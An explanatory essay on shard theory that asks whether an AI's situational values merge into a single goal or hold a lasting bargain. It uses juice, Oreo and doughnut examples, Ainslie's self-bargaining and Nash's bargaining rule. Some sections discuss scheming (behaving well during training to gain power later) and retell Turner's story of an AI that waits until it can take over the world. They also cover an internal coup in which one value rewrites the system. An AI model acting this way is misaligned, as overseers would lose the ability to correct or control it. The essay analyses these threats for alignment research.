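# Can an AI's context-dependent values settle into a lasting compromise instead of merging into one goal?

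## What does it mean for an AI's values to settle into a compromise instead of merging?

Shard theory is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. In *Shard Theory*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) claim that training gives a learning system many values, each of which influences decisions in some situations and is inactive in others. In Alex Turner's example, a person wants pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby. Proponents call such a value a shard, and a plainer name for it is a contextual value.

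Context-dependent values can conflict. Acting on one today may use up time or money needed to act on another tomorrow, so a system that can understand and modify itself has reason to address the conflict. Many alignment researchers expect it to merge its values into a single goal that it pursues in every context. Some readers of shard theory instead expect a lasting compromise, in which several values keep separate influence and reopening the compromise would not better satisfy any of them. The founders of shard theory have not given one agreed answer.

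### How reward builds a value

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system, which researchers call the agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then changes the agent so that whatever it did before a high reward becomes more likely in similar situations, and whatever it did before a low one becomes less likely. In the simplest version for neural networks, the network has adjustable weights θ and gives each action a in situation s a probability π(a|s). After each action the algorithm changes the weights by

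Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a|s)

where R is the reward, α is a small step size, and the last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more probable. Reward enters as a multiplier. It fixes the size and sign of the change, and nothing in the rule requires the finished network to represent reward at all, or to want it. Quintin Pope made the same point on the alignment podcast AXRP in 2023, when he called reward "the chisel that shapes those values".

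Large AI models usually learn first by predicting things, such as the next word in a text, which gives them a rich model of the world. Reinforcement then adjusts what they do with that model. Pope thinks the human brain works in much the same way. In his view, it constantly predicts its own sensory input, while fairly simple inborn circuits, such as one that responds to sugar, supply the reward. Because of this similarity, the theory uses small children to help explain AI.

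In Pope and Turner's main example, a baby who likes juice grabs a pouch in front of it and drinks. The sugar activates the reward circuit, and learning strengthens whatever the brain was computing just before, which was something like "if there is a pouch in front of me, grab it". This is hardly more than a reflex. On other days the pouch is out of reach or out of sight, and when the baby moves around and finds it, the same process strengthens the moving around.

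Meanwhile the baby has learned through prediction that a pouch has a location even when nobody is looking at it. The baby now guesses where the juice might be before many of its rewards, so reinforcement connects the concept of juice to action. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a later essay on the theory, lists grabbing, searching and modelling as successive helpful steps towards the same reward. Once the child can plan, these habits have become a value in the ordinary sense. When the child considers what to do, the value adds weight to plans that the child predicts will end in juice. Pope and Turner call this bidding for plans. The sugar circuit built the value, but the child plans to get juice rather than to set off that circuit.

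Social values could form in the same way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a person whose reward circuit activates when a friend smiles. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke, so the person becomes inclined to spend time with the friend when the friend is near.

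A way of thinking can activate a value, just as a physical situation can. Pope's examples include an influence that becomes active when a person is thinking rudely and pushes the next thought towards politeness, and others that operate mainly during philosophical reflection. Contextual values can therefore be abstract and far-sighted, and can be about the system's other values, which matters for the dispute about merging. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the case of people who keep Oreos out of reach because they know they would eat them. Pope replied that an agent with one fixed trade-off between biscuits and fitness would have no reason to do this, since it would weigh the two in the same way wherever the biscuits were. Keeping the Oreos out of reach makes sense if the values active during calm planning differ from those active at the sight of an Oreo, because a person can then act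 on the first set to keep the second dormant.

Pope conceded in the same interview that most of what he counts as the theory's successes are explanations of things people already knew about human behaviour. The juice story is likewise a plausible mechanism proposed after the fact. It also depends on the similarity between brains and trained networks. Pope defends that similarity at length, but a sceptic could accept part of it without accepting that brains and networks acquire values in the same way.

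### One scale for everything

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Outcomes are seldom certain, so an agent that uses such a rule compares actions by their expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) · u(o)

An action's expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes o, of the utility u(o) times the probability of o given that action. An expected-utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

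In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) imagines trainers offering an AI a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. If the AI's utility equals the number of diamonds, the sure thing is worth 2 and the gamble 2.5, so it gambles. If its utility is the square root of that number, the sure thing is worth about 1.41 and the gamble about 1.12, so it takes the two diamonds. In both cases the AI is a maximizer, and the same utility function governs all its choices, whether or not diamonds are in view. A contextual value for diamonds, by contrast, might strongly influence its choices at the edge of a mine and have no influence during a game of chess. Turner's trainers reward the gamble and penalize the sure thing, which he expects to push the AI towards the first utility function, at least in situations it represents similarly.

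The definition is looser than it looks. Pope pointed out that anything, even a brick, can be described as maximizing some function if the function is chosen afterwards. People who worry about maximizers have a narrower class in mind. In *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...*, an imagined Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer, sets aside literal expected-utility maximization and says he worries about agents that have preferences about the world as a whole and none about their own actions, because he expects these to be easier to train and more competitive. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a different objection, arguing that utility functions neglect the possibility that human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for comparing them.

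### Three ways it could end

Suppose a system has just two contextual values, one for juice and one for a friend's company, and has become smart enough to see how they interfere with each other. It skips visits when there is juice in the house and forgets to buy juice when the friend is around.

One value could take over. Training might strengthen the juice value until it is active nearly everywhere and the other value almost never affects a decision. This could also happen suddenly, if the system rewrites itself while only one of its values is active. Turner calls this second possibility an "internal coup" in the diamond story.

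The two values could also merge into a single utility function in which, say, a pouch of juice counts for 1 and an hour of company for 4 in every situation. The system would then give up an hour with the friend for five pouches but not for three. Both original values shape the function, but neither operates separately any more. A takeover and a merger preserve different things, but both leave a single standard that applies in every situation, so both can be called consolidation.

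Under a lasting compromise, the values stay separate. The system might act on its value for company while the friend is there and on its value for juice the rest of the time, as long as it shops before visits and doesn't cut them short to drink. Such a system may be unable to say how many pouches an hour of company is worth. A lasting compromise differs from a truce because reopening the arrangement would not serve either value better, by that value's own standard. Almost no one today would meet this condition, because people act on an impulse some days and resist it on others.

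Saying that an AI's values bargain is a useful figure of speech. A contextual value is a pattern of computation inside one system, and calling it a party to a deal means that the system behaves as if each such pattern had interests and could hold out for them. The Alignment Forum's topic page *Shard Theory* suggests that this could be accurate for large networks, whose contextual values might be sophisticated enough to be "well-modeled as playing negotiation games with each other". It also suggests that such negotiation might explain akrasia, the habit of acting against one's own better judgement. Bargaining could lead to merging as well as to a lasting compromise, since the parties might agree to merge.

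### Who expects what

Pope comes closest to describing a lasting compromise. On AXRP he told Filan to think of human values as "negotiated coalitions" more than as single final objectives. He once expected contextual values to make every trade that would benefit them, which would bring a system close to expected-utility maximization. He now thinks this is possible in principle but would take far too much computation. He also predicted that future machine-learning systems either won't pursue roughly the same thing in every context or will be of little use if they do. His example was a language model that its trainers had pushed too hard towards positive sentiment. It steered conversations towards a wedding party, and when it couldn't, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding party.

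The anecdote is weaker evidence than it first appears. An agent with one fixed goal can pursue it by very different means in different places, so it need not be useless in the way a model stuck on one topic is. Filan made nearly this objection on the spot, saying that it takes flexibility to bring every conversation round to a wedding. Pope's broader view is that people and models are best described as moving from one goal to another as their circumstances and thoughts change, and it does not depend on the wedding party. He describes how values are arranged and why merging them fully would have too many drawbacks, but he does not claim that the coalition is permanent. That claim would need a separate argument that the arrangement would survive further training and self-modification.

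Turner's diamond story, by contrast, ends in merging. The AI in it values diamonds, power, reward, games and human approval, and these values differ in strength and in the situations that activate them. Once the AI can modify itself, its values reach a one-time agreement, which Turner calls a values handshake, that produces a "reflectively stable, globally activated utility function". Reflectively stable means that the system would keep its values as they are after thinking about them, even with the power to change them. Turner is one of the theory's two main founders, and he states this outcome without qualification.

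Turner warned that he was making up details, many of which would turn out wrong, and that the story was not his best guess at how general AI would arrive. In December 2022 he added a note that the story was not meant to produce a diamond maximizer. He thought it "extremely hard and anti-natural" to get an agent that, after reflection, pursues one familiar quantity, such as diamonds. The note is consistent with the story's ending, because a single utility function can reward many different things. The one in the story rewards time spent near diamonds and games won as well as diamonds acquired.

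Turner meant the story's ending seriously. When asked on the forum whether agents made of contextual values would eventually become something like expected-utility maximizers, he said that a wide range of them would. He considered this a fairly mild claim because he sees a utility function as a measure that the agent makes for its own use. Some of the programme's critics expect the same outcome but are much more worried about it. They expect a maturing AI to work out what its values are and combine them into one function, which might lead to behaviour nothing like what its developers saw in training.

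The strong thesis is that a capable AI could keep its values in a lasting compromise and never come to pursue one merged utility function. This is an interpretation of shard theory, not an established part of it. Much of the basis for it comes from Pope, but Turner, who accepts the same account of how values form, expects many such minds to end up as optimizers of expected utility.

### The link to scheming

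The answer matters for the concern that an advanced AI might scheme, which means behaving well during training and testing because it expects to gain by it later, when it has more power and less supervision. Many arguments that AI systems would scheme depend on the system having one goal that persists into deployment, which gives it a reason to protect that goal from retraining and wait. If the values in control during a test differ from those in control when an opportunity comes, it is less clear which values the system would serve by waiting.

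Having several values does not remove the danger by itself, as Turner's own story shows. His AI realizes that stealing diamonds while people could still stop it would be unwise, so it waits until it can take over the world. It starts waiting well before the values handshake, while it still has separate values for power, games and human approval. To wait like this, the AI needs only one value, for diamonds, that training has made active in most situations.

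## How could values that are active in different situations strike a bargain and keep it?

In shard theory, different values can bargain during planning. Pope and Turner give the example of a small child with a juice pouch behind them and a friendly adult in front. A child who kept turning from one to the other would reach neither, and learning tends to penalize this kind of dithering. The child therefore ends up with a planner that settles on one course of action even when several values influence the planner at once.

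Turner sketches such a planner in a footnote to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. The system starts with a rough plan, such as staying in the room, and its model of the world predicts what would follow. The system then changes the plan slightly, perhaps to going to the kitchen, and the model predicts again. All the values use the same forecasts to bid for or against plans, so a value can favour a plan that was never rewarded. Turner's AI was never rewarded for taking over server farms, but its diamond value supports doing so because the model predicts that this would lead to more diamonds.

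One simple way to write this down, more definite than anything Pope or Turner has committed to, is

score(p) = Σ bᵢ(c) · vᵢ(oₚ)

Here c is the present situation and oₚ is the outcome that the world model predicts for plan p. The term vᵢ measures how much value i favours that outcome, and bᵢ(c) measures how strongly value i bids in situation c. The system carries out the plan with the highest score. The outcomes may lie years ahead, but the strength of each bid depends on the present situation, and this mismatch causes most of the difficulty in keeping a bargain.

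### Putting numbers on the bids

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, a post on the same forum, starts from the complaint that nobody could quantify the theory's concepts, which made its explanations hard to disprove. The post proposes a fixed function that takes a context and returns each value's bids. In its example, an agent with one value for doughnuts and another for being thin walks through rooms that may contain a doughnut or a mirror.

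| Context | Bids for doughnuts | Bids for thinness |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

Contexts can overlap, and the post leaves open how to combine them. With one doughnut in the room and another next door, adding the bids gives doughnuts a lead of 15 to 2, while multiplying them gives 50 to 1. A second doughnut in the same room should probably count for less than the first, but the post has no rule for how much less.

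The post suggests settling such questions with an experiment in which a simulated agent moves around a grid whose squares are empty or hold a doughnut or a mirror. Eating a doughnut would earn a reward of 1 at once and a penalty of 10 several steps later. The best policy would therefore be to eat none, but the immediate reward would still train an appetite for them. The agent might also earn half a point for avoiding a room with a doughnut in it, to help it form a value for thinness.

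Researchers studying a real trained agent, such as one that looks for cheese in a maze, would begin by guessing its values and contexts. It might have one value for moving towards the cheese and another for moving to the upper right corner, with bids that depend on the distance to the cheese or the time since the start. The guess fails if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts what the agent does. It also fails if the only function that works is a list of the agent's moves in every possible situation, since such a list could fit any behaviour. This test is limited because a failure would refute only one proposed set of values and contexts, and a supporter could always propose another.

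A reader of the post asked what stops someone from explaining any behaviour by saying that a value had bid for it, and whether the answer was that each value is a reasonably far-sighted maximizer of expected utility. The author replied that this was basically right. That assumption does restrict the theory, but it fits badly with the founders' own estimate that most contextual values optimize only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does, since something that simple can't hold out for better terms. Proponents also give an answer that doesn't require sophisticated values, which is that a value should be active only in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. For example, people obey cruel orders from a man in a lab coat, and it would count against the theory if they became just as obedient around chihuahuas.

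The table describes a voting rule rather than a bargain, because each value uses whatever bids it gets in each room. To bargain, the doughnut value would have to hold back in one room in exchange for the thinness value holding back in another. The post says values may have access to one another's plans, and perhaps to commitment devices, which are ways of binding oneself in advance. It assumes people have these but suggests that current reinforcement-learning agents may be too simple for them.

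### When one party is absent

Suppose the system that values juice and a friend's company has settled on a deal that lets it spend its money on juice, except for the train fare to the friend. On a hot afternoon, it sees juice in a shop while its value for company is inactive, so that value's bid is zero. The world model may accurately forecast that buying the juice will leave too little money for the visit, but the forecast doesn't affect the choice because no active value gives weight to that loss.

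Turner argues that a system trained to predict its own observations will learn to predict which of its values will be active later, because its observations depend on what it does. An agent that ignored the effect of a bag of pretzels on its own behaviour would wrongly expect to walk past the bag and leave the house. Getting this knowledge to influence a decision is harder. Since thoughts can activate values, a passing thought of the friend might be enough, if something prompted it at the right moment. Alternatively, the system might have a broader value for keeping to its own arrangements that is also active in the shop.

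The amount of computation required made Pope doubt that values would make every useful trade, and it also makes it hard to give each inactive value its proper weight. As he explained on AXRP, the system would have to forecast all the situations it was going to meet and check them against all its values, and the number of possibilities probably grows exponentially. If it misjudged which situations were coming, it would also weight the values wrongly. A practical system could at best represent its inactive values roughly, so the active ones could still get more weight than they should.

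### The Oreos, step by step

People who keep Oreos out of reach show how much a value can achieve while it is active. When someone plans the week's shopping, their world model predicts that they will see and eat a packet left on the counter, but not one at the back of a high cupboard. Their value for fitness leads them to choose the cupboard, without ever having to outweigh their appetite.

The doughnut table shows the same result in numbers. In a room with a doughnut, the appetite for doughnuts outweighs thinness by 10 to 1. In an unremarkable room, the table gives the two values equal weight, although the text beside it gives thinness a slight edge. With that edge, an agent that can predict its own behaviour will choose a door that leads away from the doughnuts. It has to choose before a doughnut is in the next room, because by then the appetite already outweighs thinness by 5 to 1.

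This trick is clever, but it isn't a bargain, because the appetite gets nothing and plays no part in the decision. The trick also works in reverse, since a person holding an Oreo might sign up for a weekly delivery. A real compromise would give the appetite something, such as two biscuits every Saturday, and the person would still keep to it after seeing the packet on a Tuesday.

Proponents give the similar example of someone who turns down a well-paid path through law school for fear that it would make them more egoistic. A critic on the forum objected that any agent that wants to preserve its goals would avoid a place that might change them, whether those goals come from a coalition of values or a single utility function. This objection works for law school, where the danger is a lasting change of character, but less well for Oreos, because one glimpse of a biscuit is enough to change what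 the person does without changing their character.

Nobody can hide every temptation, so a lasting deal must also hold when one is visible. Filan, a vegan, gave the example of seeing meat on a menu and deciding against it for reasons unrelated to taste. Pope replied that Filan was unusual in this, and suggested that people learn a preference for symmetry in their moral beliefs, which can lead them to extend a principle to creatures unlike themselves. That might explain why the value is active when Filan reads the menu, but not what keeps a person to a resolution when the wish to break it is stronger.

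### Ainslie's bargain with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has a detailed answer for people, and proponents of shard theory have pointed to his work. *Précis of Breakdown of Will* (Ainslie, 2005) describes conventional theories as assuming a governing faculty that discounts future rewards at a constant rate, so that each further day of delay takes away the same fraction of a reward's value. Someone who discounts this way may be impatient, but the passing of time alone will never reverse their preference between two rewards with fixed dates.

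Real preferences do reverse. *It will be worth it, in the end*, a recent paper on everyday choices of this kind, traces the idea to early experiments on animals. Ainslie observed that animals, like people, tend to choose the larger of two rewards when both are some way off and the smaller one when it is close. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, gives the formula for this hyperbolic discounting:

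present value = value if immediate / (1 + k · delay)

where k measures impatience. Take k = 1 per day, a night of drinking worth 30, and some benefit of staying sober worth 100 that arrives three days after that night. Ten days ahead, the drinking is worth 30/11, or about 2.7, and the sober option 100/14, or about 7.1, so the person resolves not to drink. On the night itself the drinking is worth the full 30 and the sober option 100/4, which is 25. The preference changed about seven hours earlier, though the person learned nothing new.

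Ainslie thinks people resist temptation by treating each choice as a test case for the choices they can expect of themselves later. Suppose the same temptation returns every week, and the person believes tonight's choice will decide the next two as well. Drinking on all three nights is now worth 30 + 3.75 + 2, or 35.75. Staying sober is worth 25 + 9.1 + 5.6, or about 39.7. The temptation is as strong as before, but the person now has enough reason to resist it, because they would also lose the later benefits by giving in.

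Ainslie describes a person's successive selves as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but all lose if cheating becomes the rule. He calls the result a "self-enforcing contract". Each self has a reason to resist temptation now because it expects later selves to cooperate, and cheating would destroy that expectation. The contract is upheld this way, without a court or a separate faculty of will.

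The bargain's weak point is deciding what counts as cheating. If the person can believe that today is special, a drink today needn't predict drinking next week, so people try out excuses on themselves to see which are credible. A lapse without a credible excuse can end the whole bargain. Ainslie cites an experiment with alcoholic volunteers in which believing they had drunk alcohol led to craving and the alcohol itself did not, which suggests that the damage comes from what the lapse means to the drinker. Even a sign of weakness in an unrelated matter, such as putting off a chore, can lower a recovering alcoholic's confidence in staying sober. Ainslie interprets the advice to stay sober one day at a time as a way to restart the bargaining when a person has little trust left in grand resolutions.

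The direct evidence for the mechanism is modest. People chose the larger, later reward more often when experimenters pointed out that their present choice might predict their later ones, though not as often as people whose first choice bound them for the whole series. Ainslie himself calls the brain-imaging work rudimentary and far from definitive.

### What carries over to an AI

Ainslie thinks people inherited the hyperbolic curve from their animal ancestors, and an AI has no such ancestry. The standard method in reinforcement learning discounts by a constant factor per step, which doesn't produce the preference reversals he describes. Contextual values can produce another kind of reversal, triggered by seeing a biscuit rather than by how soon it is available. Ainslie is aware of explanations based on aroused appetites, but he considers the curve more fundamental.

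Even when tempted, Ainslie's drinker gives some weight to every future benefit, and those small weights add up. But a contextual value that is inactive adds nothing, no matter how many future occasions the system considers. Treating a lapse as a precedent can therefore restrain the juice value only if the lapse would also lead to a worse outcome by the juice value's own standard.

The juice value might keep the deal if the other value can retaliate. The value for company could steer the system past the shop on the way to the friend, so that there is no juice at home the next day. Suppose that breaking the deal gains the juice value 3 units today but loses it 1 unit on every later occasion, and that after each occasion another follows with probability p. The expected loss is p/(1 − p), so keeping the deal is better only if p is above three quarters. Future losses would also have to affect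 each value's current bids, and the system would have to remember who broke the deal. Turner's imagined AI at least has the memory, because it trains continuously without resets. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh would have no record of past broken deals to learn from.

Precedents matter to people partly because people can't inspect their own minds directly. A drinker predicts whether he will drink next week by looking at whether he drinks tonight. Turner expects an advanced AI to be able to read its own weights and to test copies of itself in isolation. Such a system could learn most of what a single lapse would reveal by these more direct means. A lapse would therefore do less damage to the bargain, but the fear of setting a precedent would also restrain the system less. Weaker systems might rely on precedent more, as people do. In 2023 Pope judged GPT-4 to be far less introspectively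 aware than a person.

Ainslie's account also raises a problem for the doughnut table. In *“Eyes Open” Self Control* he argues that bargaining by self-prediction needs neither a separate will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. He also argues that nobody can uniquely predict its outcome from the prior incentives. Two people with the same appetites in front of the same drink may choose differently because one lapsed last week. If an AI bargained this way, a fixed function from its surroundings to its bids would fail to predict its behaviour, and researchers might conclude that it had no contextual values. They could count the AI's own history as part of the context, but with enough history included, hardly any situation would occur twice, and the function would start to turn into the list that was supposed to count as a failure.

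An AI could also enforce the bargain through safeguards built into itself instead of relying on precedents. Turner's AI considers tripwires that restore an earlier version of it if its values shift in certain ways, and limits on how strongly each value can be activated. These would work even when the value they protect is inactive. But whatever can install a safeguard in one situation may be able to remove it in another.

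### The internal coup

One problem Turner's AI faces in keeping its values stable is an internal coup, in which a briefly dominant value changes the balance among them. Turner compares this to a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop.

If the doughnut agent could edit its own table, then in a room with a doughnut the vote would be 10 to 1 for any edit that produced more doughnuts. One such edit would raise the doughnut bid to 100 in every room, so the thinness value would lose even in front of a mirror. The threat of retaliation would not prevent this, because the edit that breaks the deal also removes the thinness value's power to respond. In the calculation above, a similar edit would let the juice value escape all later punishment for cheating.

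In a coup, as in hiding the Oreos, the active value weakens a rival that is inactive at the time. The main difference is that a coup is harder to undo. A person who hides the Oreos on Monday can fetch them on Tuesday, and a person with a craving can't delete their wish to be healthy. But a system that can rewrite itself may be able to delete a value during a single period when a rival is active. Such a period wouldn't have to arise by chance. In Turner's example, an AI's diamond value governs it throughout training, but the situations it meets after deployment activate its value for power more strongly.

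In Turner's story, the AI can also return to a saved version once it notices that something has gone wrong, provided the rollback is still "motivationally possible". After a thorough coup it may not be, because the values that favored a rollback would be too weak to cause one. An automatic tripwire avoids this problem as long as the dominant value can't switch it off first. A compulsory delay before any self-modification might do more. If the system had to pass through several different situations before a change took effect, values that were inactive when the change was proposed could bid against it. The delay rule would itself need protection from any value it obstructed.

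Someone on the forum asked what would stop some values from dominating and extinguishing others, and whether there was reason to expect an equilibrium. A proponent answered that nothing would stop this except the threatened values fighting for their own interests and succeeding to some extent. He added that people hold many values and guard them fairly carefully. But people can't quickly edit themselves, so the comparison may not hold for an AI that can.

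### The missing middle

All of these arrangements require values that can use forecasts, and the more elaborate ones require values that can anticipate one another. But shard theory begins with values that are hardly more than reflexes. In March 2024 the alignment researcher Richard Ngo complained that its proponents had skipped the most interesting question, "how do rational agents emerge from collections of shards?" He thought shard theory mostly restated the usual assumption of machine-learning researchers that networks are sets of heuristics, or rules of thumb, and didn't count as a theory or even a hypothesis. He wanted an account of how simple heuristics combine into progressively larger units, each level more goal-directed than the one below, an idea he traced back to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. He thought the proponents had avoided this question because they were so determined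 to refute the picture of the rational maximizer.

Turner replied that he had not ignored the question and had once written about it in some detail. He had more to say, but he got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material, and theory came to seem less urgent than checking whether real networks develop several situational values at all. He also disagreed that the theory added nothing. He said that researchers who speak of heuristics usually mean a collection of shallow statistical functions, while he meant interlocking functions from which intelligence is gradually built.

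An earlier critic had pointed out that the diamond story starts with rules such as "if a diamond is near, go to it" and later has values with their own beliefs and desires that negotiate with one another, but doesn't explain the stage in between. In the critic's view, this only moved the old puzzle of how a bag of heuristics becomes a rational agent inside the agent. Turner agreed that overall there was "a substantial gap here", though he said he had some unpublished models and that an applicant to work with him had proposed a way to study how the negotiation turns out. He was also trying to write pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, for how a system made of contextual values might plan and reflect.

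## Is a settled bargain just a utility function under another name?

To illustrate why contextual values might merge, Turner describes a mind that cares about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others. It daydreams about dogs when it should be working, so it works badly and ends up with fewer diamonds and less to give to dogs. Both values therefore give the mind reason to adopt a way of deciding that keeps them from interfering with each other.

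This gives the values a reason to make a deal but doesn't determine what kind. They could fix one exchange rate between dogs and diamonds for every situation, and the system would then maximize a single utility function. They could also strike a bargain that no fixed rate reproduces. Turner gives no numbers, so the example below uses illustrative ones to show how the two kinds of deal can differ.

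### Dry weeks and wet weeks

Suppose the system has twenty free hours a week. Its value for dogs controls the ten morning hours, because a dog is in sight then, and its value for diamonds controls the ten evening hours. In a dry week, a morning hour can produce either 1 unit of care for dogs or 3 diamonds, and an evening hour either 3 units of care or 1 diamond, so each value controls the hours that would be more productive for the other. In a wet week, rain uncovers more diamonds and spoils the evening walks, so a morning hour can produce either 1 unit of care or 4 diamonds, and an evening hour either 1 unit of care or 1 diamond. Each value depends only on its own total, and every unit counts the same.

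Without a deal, each value uses its own hours for itself, and the week ends with 10 units of care and 10 diamonds, or (10, 10), whatever the weather. In a dry week, the values can do much better by exchanging hours, so that the system mines in the mornings and looks after dogs in the evenings, which gives (30, 30). In a wet week, the same exchange gives (10, 40), so the dog-value gains nothing. For it to gain in a wet week, some of the morning hours must go to dogs, and the values have to agree on how many.

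The best-known rule for such problems comes from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they strike no bargain, and picks the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains:

(x − d₁) · (y − d₂)

Here x and y are the units of care and the diamonds, and d₁ and d₂ are both 10. In a dry week, the exchange gives a product of 20 · 20 = 400, and no other use of the hours gives more. In a wet week, if dogs get all the evenings and t of the morning hours, the gains are t and 30 − 4t, and their product is highest when t is 3.75.

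| | Morning hour | Evening hour | No deal | Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry week | 1 care or 3 diamonds | 3 care or 1 diamond | (10, 10) | (30, 30) |
| Wet week | 1 care or 4 diamonds | 1 care or 1 diamond | (10, 10) | (13.75, 25) |

The philosophers Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the same rule inside a single mind by treating the moral theories that a person finds credible as the parties. They admit that the disagreement point is hard to identify, because moral theories bargain only metaphorically and there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. The disagreement point is easier to identify for contextual values, because without an agreement, whichever value is active would determine what the AI does, as it did before.

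A merged utility function would instead give dogs a weight w and diamonds a weight 1 − w, and the system would use every hour for whatever scores higher. In a dry week, it would spend the mornings on dogs only if w were above 3/4, and the evenings on diamonds only if w were below 1/4. Any weight in between leads to (30, 30), the same result as the bargain, so observing dry weeks alone can't distinguish the two. In a wet week, the bargain divides the mornings between dogs and diamonds. A system maximizing the weighted sum would do this only if a morning hour scored the same either way, which requires w to be exactly 0.8. With that weight, it would spend every hour of a dry week on dogs and finish with (40, 0), so no single weight reproduces both bargains.

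### The same options, a different choice

Someone who thinks the bargain is a utility function in disguise has a quick answer, which is to drop the weighted sum and use a curved function. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms (a form that also appears when neural networks combine predictions), so a system that maximizes

log(x − 10) + log(y − 10)

will choose (30, 30) in dry weeks and (13.75, 25) in wet ones. This is a single scale that ranks every combination of care and diamonds that both values would accept. As long as nothing is uncertain and the disagreement point stays at (10, 10), the bargain does amount to a utility function.

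Now suppose that in a wet week the diamond-value is active in the mornings and the dog-value in the evenings, the reverse of before. The system has the same options, but without a deal it now ends the week at (10, 40), and no change would help one value without hurting the other. The bargain therefore stays at (10, 40), whereas it previously reached (13.75, 25). A function that ranks outcomes by care and diamonds would make the same choice both times, because it doesn't depend on which value was active when. One could still describe the bargain with a utility function by making that timing part of the outcome, but this comes close to the trick Pope had in mind when he said that even a brick maximizes something.

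A settled bargain can also differ from a utility function in how it ranks gambles. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a donor, James, who is torn between two moral theories. One favours giving his whole budget to fight poverty, the other to animal welfare, and on each theory every extra pound for its cause is worth the same. If James has equal confidence in the two theories, and the disagreement point is the worst available result for each, then under Nash's rule he should divide the money equally. A coin toss that sends the whole budget to one cause or the other ranks level with the equal split, and above simply choosing either cause. An expected-utility maximizer can't rank the options this way, because it values a coin toss at the average of its two prizes, which can't be higher than both.

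Nash's rule breaks a principle called independence, which implies that if two prizes are equally good, a lottery between them is equally good too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat the violation as a fault in itself, but they dislike what comes with it, because they doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum. When values have to coexist, however, preferring the toss to a fixed winner makes some sense, since each value has a chance until the coin lands.

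### The cost of bargaining one week at a time

The weekly bargains have a weakness that shows only when dry and wet weeks are considered together. Suppose the two are equally likely, and take one of each. The bargains produce 43.75 units of care and 55 diamonds in total. In the dry week, moving a morning hour from mining to dogs loses 3 diamonds for each unit of care gained. In the wet week, moving a morning hour from dogs to mining gains 4 diamonds for each unit of care lost. The system can therefore give dogs 3.75 more hours in the dry week and 3.75 fewer in the wet one. The dry week then produces 33.75 units of care and 18.75 diamonds, and the wet week produces 10 units of care and 40 diamonds. Total care is unchanged, and there are 3.75 more diamonds.

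A dog-weight of 3/4, fixed before anyone knows the weather, permits this plan. At that weight, a morning hour in a dry week scores the same whether it goes to dogs or diamonds, so the system can divide it in any way, while a wet morning hour clearly scores higher if it goes to diamonds. The pull towards merging, in its simplest form, arises because the weekly bargains use different rates of exchange in different weeks, and wherever the rates differ, the system can gain by moving hours until they match.

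Roger Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981) proves a general version for rules that choose one outcome from the set available to a group. A rule must maximize a weighted sum if it never wastes a possible gain and is linear. Roughly, linearity means that the parties get the same expected results whether they settle before or after they learn which situation they are in. For two parties, *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) adds the converse and shows that the rules meeting both conditions are the weighted sums that break ties in an egalitarian way. Ties matter in the example too, because a weight of 3/4 doesn't by itself determine how the system spends its dry mornings.

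Even Nash's rule leads to fixed weights here if the values bargain only once. Applied to the two weeks together, with a disagreement point of (20, 20), it selects (30, 30) for the dry week and (10, 40) for the wet one. Any fixed dog-weight between 1/2 and 3/4 would select the same outcomes. But the dog-value then gets 40 units over the two weeks, compared with 43.75 from separate bargains, so it would have reason to insist on bargaining separately.

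Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same sensitivity in another case. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She finds two moral theories equally credible. One puts most of its weight on the donation, and the other puts most of its weight on the killing. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny tosses a coin for each under Nash's rule. If they bargain over the decisions together, she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, because each theory then gets the option it prefers in the decision it weights most.

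The philosophers count this against Nash's rule because nobody can bargain over every decision at once, and any narrower grouping of decisions seems arbitrary. In a system made of contextual values, though, the grouping is a fact about the system, because its situations divide its decisions before any bargaining starts. How far the system consolidates would depend on how many situations one agreement among its values can cover.

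### Why the better plan is easier to break

The plan that produces more diamonds also gives the values more reason to go back on it. In a wet week, the dog-value gets 10 units under the plan, the same as it would get with no deal. It therefore loses nothing by refusing to cooperate, and a new bargain would give it 13.75. In a dry week, the diamond-value would gain from a new bargain, getting 30 diamonds instead of 18.75.

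The prospect of future weeks could keep the values to the plan, depending on what happens after one of them breaks it. If they return to weekly bargaining, the dog-value loses nothing on average, because the plan gave all the extra gain to diamonds. Giving dogs slightly more of the dry mornings would easily fix this. A return to no deal at all would be a far stronger deterrent, because the dog-value would then lose 23.75 units in every dry week. Like the juice value's deal, this one would depend on memory and the power to retaliate.

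Both arrangements are therefore unstable. Before the weather is known, both values could do better than the weekly bargains, and afterwards one of them would gain from reopening the merged plan. Richard Ngo discusses this kind of temptation in his post *Coalitional agency*, which considers an agent that breaks its past self's commitments and asks "what stops my future self from breaking commitments made by me?" He thinks many agents might converge on keeping such commitments because self-trust benefits all their later selves, but he describes the idea as speculative.

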